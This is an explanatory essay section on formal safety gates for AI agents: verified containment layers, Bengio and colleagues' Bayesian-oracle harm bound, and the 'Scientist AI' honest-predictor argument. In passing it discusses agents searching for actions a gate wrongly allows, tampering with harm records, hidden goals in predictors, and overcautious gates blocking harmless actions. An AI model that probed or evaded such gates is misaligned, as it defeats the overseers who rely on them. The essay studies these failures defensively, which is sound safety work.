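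HACMS showed that a proof can hold up against determined attackers. But the engineers had proved properties of software, which is unusually easy to model because code is a formal object. Nobody proved that the helicopter would stay in the air. Space missions show how much a proof about software leaves out. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%.

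The same approach can protect the boundary around an agent. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a verified layer that checks each action's type and arguments against the system's state. The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot bypass that layer, and, like seL4's guarantee, it does not cover hardware faults. It also does not cover deception or manipulation, because detecting those requires interpreting the agent's messages. HACMS is therefore good evidence for gates around a fixed set of tools, but much weaker evidence for gates that must predict how people will react.

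### Weighing many theories instead of trusting one

If nobody can write one reliable model of the world, a gate could use many models, each weighted by the evidence for it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what such a gate could guarantee.

They call each model a theory. It gives the probability of every possible series of observations, and the probability that a proposed action causes harm. Each theory starts with a prior, its weight before any data, and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, its weight after the data. Suppose four theories remain:

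| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
| C | 4% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 1.2%, but if D is true, the chance is 90%. A cautious gate should therefore use the plausible theory that predicts the highest chance of harm.

To define "plausible", Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let K be the set they keep. If

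α < δ · prior of the true theory

then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm predicted by any theory in K

In the proof, the data come from the true theory, so they rarely lower its posterior much. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If that never happens, its posterior stays above α. Since all the posteriors add up to 1, the true theory then always passes the test and stays in K, so the highest prediction in K is at least as high as the true theory's.

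With α = 2%, K contains A, B and C, and the assumed risk is 5%. With α = 0.5%, K also contains D, and the assumed risk rises to 90%. For a guarantee with δ = 5%, the true theory's prior must have been above 40% if α = 2%, or above 10% if α = 0.5%.

The bound covers every action, so an agent cannot get past the gate by searching for an action it wrongly allows. That search could work against a learned model that is accurate only on average. Unlike Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shield, the gate also doesn't require knowing which model is right.

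Bengio and colleagues' method requires the true theory to be among those it considers, with a prior probability above zero. This is hard to satisfy when each theory has to describe the whole world. They hope later work can use partial theories instead, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong.

A small prior also makes the gate extremely cautious. A common choice is to halve a theory's prior for each additional bit needed to write it down. A true theory of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. Since α must be smaller still, K would include theories that are almost certainly false. Data can remove many of them. If each observation provides a tenth of a bit of evidence against a false theory of the same length, that theory drops out of K after about 10,000 observations.

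Some false theories never drop out, because they agree with the true theory about everything observed so far. For example, a theory might predict that the next email will ruin its recipient, even though no earlier email did. No past data can refute it, and if it stays in K, the gate blocks the email. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behavior.

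The same feature can be useful when a record of harm is only a proxy. The theories "the goods arrived" and "the system recorded a delivery" make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, both theories stay in K. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate can block even the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm (D in the table) no longer underestimates the risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

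They tested these gates on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories about how the arms pay. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so seeking reward is dangerous. The gate based on K rejected almost every action when α was near zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was near 1. At values in between, it did about as well as a gate that averaged the theories. The bound was valid but brought no clear practical benefit, even in a world where the list of theories was complete.

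For larger problems, nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them. An agent might then find actions for which the estimate is wrong. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that a predictor can be accurate about what an agent usually does and still be wrong about the alternatives.

### Training an honest predictor

A neural network that estimates harm might also have aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and suggested using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argued formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of such a system.

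Their training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains what people say instead of imitating it. Training would reward the predictor only for matching the posterior, not for what happens after someone uses its answers. It could still forecast the consequences of an action. The guardrail would block an action if the predicted odds of harm from acting exceeded those from doing nothing by too much.

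The theorem states that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

The paper groups all possible predictors by their distance from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favors some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million.

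These numbers are invented, because the paper does not measure C or R for a real system. It argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The argument is plausible for a long-running plot, but it does not cover a harm that needs only one wrong answer, such as approving an email that leaks a secret. The paper also describes what separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing so.

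Even if every assumption holds, the result applies only to hidden goals. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

Scientist AI does not settle the dispute about modeling either. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety, including one for Scientist AI, depends on a world model. The 2026 theorem measures danger relative to the posterior, meaning what someone could reasonably conclude from the available data, rather than relative to the real world. If the data contain no hint that an action is dangerous, even a perfectly honest predictor will let it through.
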